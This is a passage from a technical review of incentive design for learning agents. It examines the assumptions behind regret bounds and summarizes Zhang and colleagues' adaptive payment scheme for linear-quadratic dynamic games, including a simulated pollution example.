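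The regret measure leaves out what the planner spends. The theorem also requires each agent's cost to curve upward and the desired action to lie between the ends of the range of actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails both conditions. An agent that best-responds never cooperates for a payment of 0.99 and always does for 1.01, so every response is at one end of the range and the planner would discard all of them. The planner could find the threshold by trying different payments, as Helou's principal does, but not with these equations.

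The most important assumption for reinforcement learners is that agents move to their best response immediately. Suppose the agent with the cost x + 0.5x² starts at −1 and follows its gradient with a step size of 0.1. At a price of −1.5, its best response is 0.5, but one update only takes it to −0.85. The planner would conclude that the marginal cost at −0.85 is 1.5, when it is 0.15. To avoid this error, the planner would need to wait for the agent to finish learning, or model the agent's updates as LIO and MetaGrad do.

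### When the agents' choices interact

In that model, one agent's best action never depends on what the others do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*. Several agents act on a shared state, such as the level of pollution in two seas, which changes linearly with their actions. Each agent has its own target for the state and its own weights on two costs, one for missing the target and one for effort. All costs are quadratic. The planner knows how the state evolves but not the agents' targets or weights.

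Play happens in seasons of several steps. At the start of each season, the planner announces a payment to each agent that is linear in the state and that agent's action, plus a constant. Afterwards, it observes the states and everyone's actions with some noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when preferences are known, payments of this form can make the socially best behaviour the only equilibrium while adding up to zero across agents. Using this simple form therefore loses no welfare in their model.

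The equilibrium conditions are again linear in the unknown preferences, but the noise now affects the states and actions that multiply these preferences. This would bias ordinary least squares, so the estimator subtracts the expected effect of the noise. The planner probes by adding a random disturbance to every payment, rather than in a separate phase. The disturbance shrinks like h^(−γ), where h is the season.

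A smaller disturbance disrupts behaviour less but reveals less about preferences. With the best choice of γ, the bound on average regret (here the excess social cost per season) shrinks roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) after H seasons, where n is the number of state variables. Halving the bound takes about 32 times as many seasons with two variables, and about 2,000 times as many with five. The average net payment also goes to zero, but more slowly.

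Zhang and colleagues simulated three countries that pollute two bodies of water, with seasons of 15 steps. Average regret and net payments both approached zero, although the disturbance shrank more slowly than the theory recommends. When a planner estimated preferences without adding disturbances, its estimates stopped improving at a much larger error. The researchers plotted that planner's estimation error and a measure of how informative its data were, but not its regret. The comparison therefore shows that adding disturbances improves the estimates, but not how much it improves the outcome.

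The theorem assumes that in every season the agents play an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each commits to a full plan of actions that is best against the others' plans. To do this from the first season, they would need to know each other's preferences, which the planner doesn't know, or have finished adapting to one another. They also have to treat each season separately. Otherwise, a country could deliberately cut pollution less than its subsidy justified, so that the planner would infer that its costs were higher and offer it more the next season.
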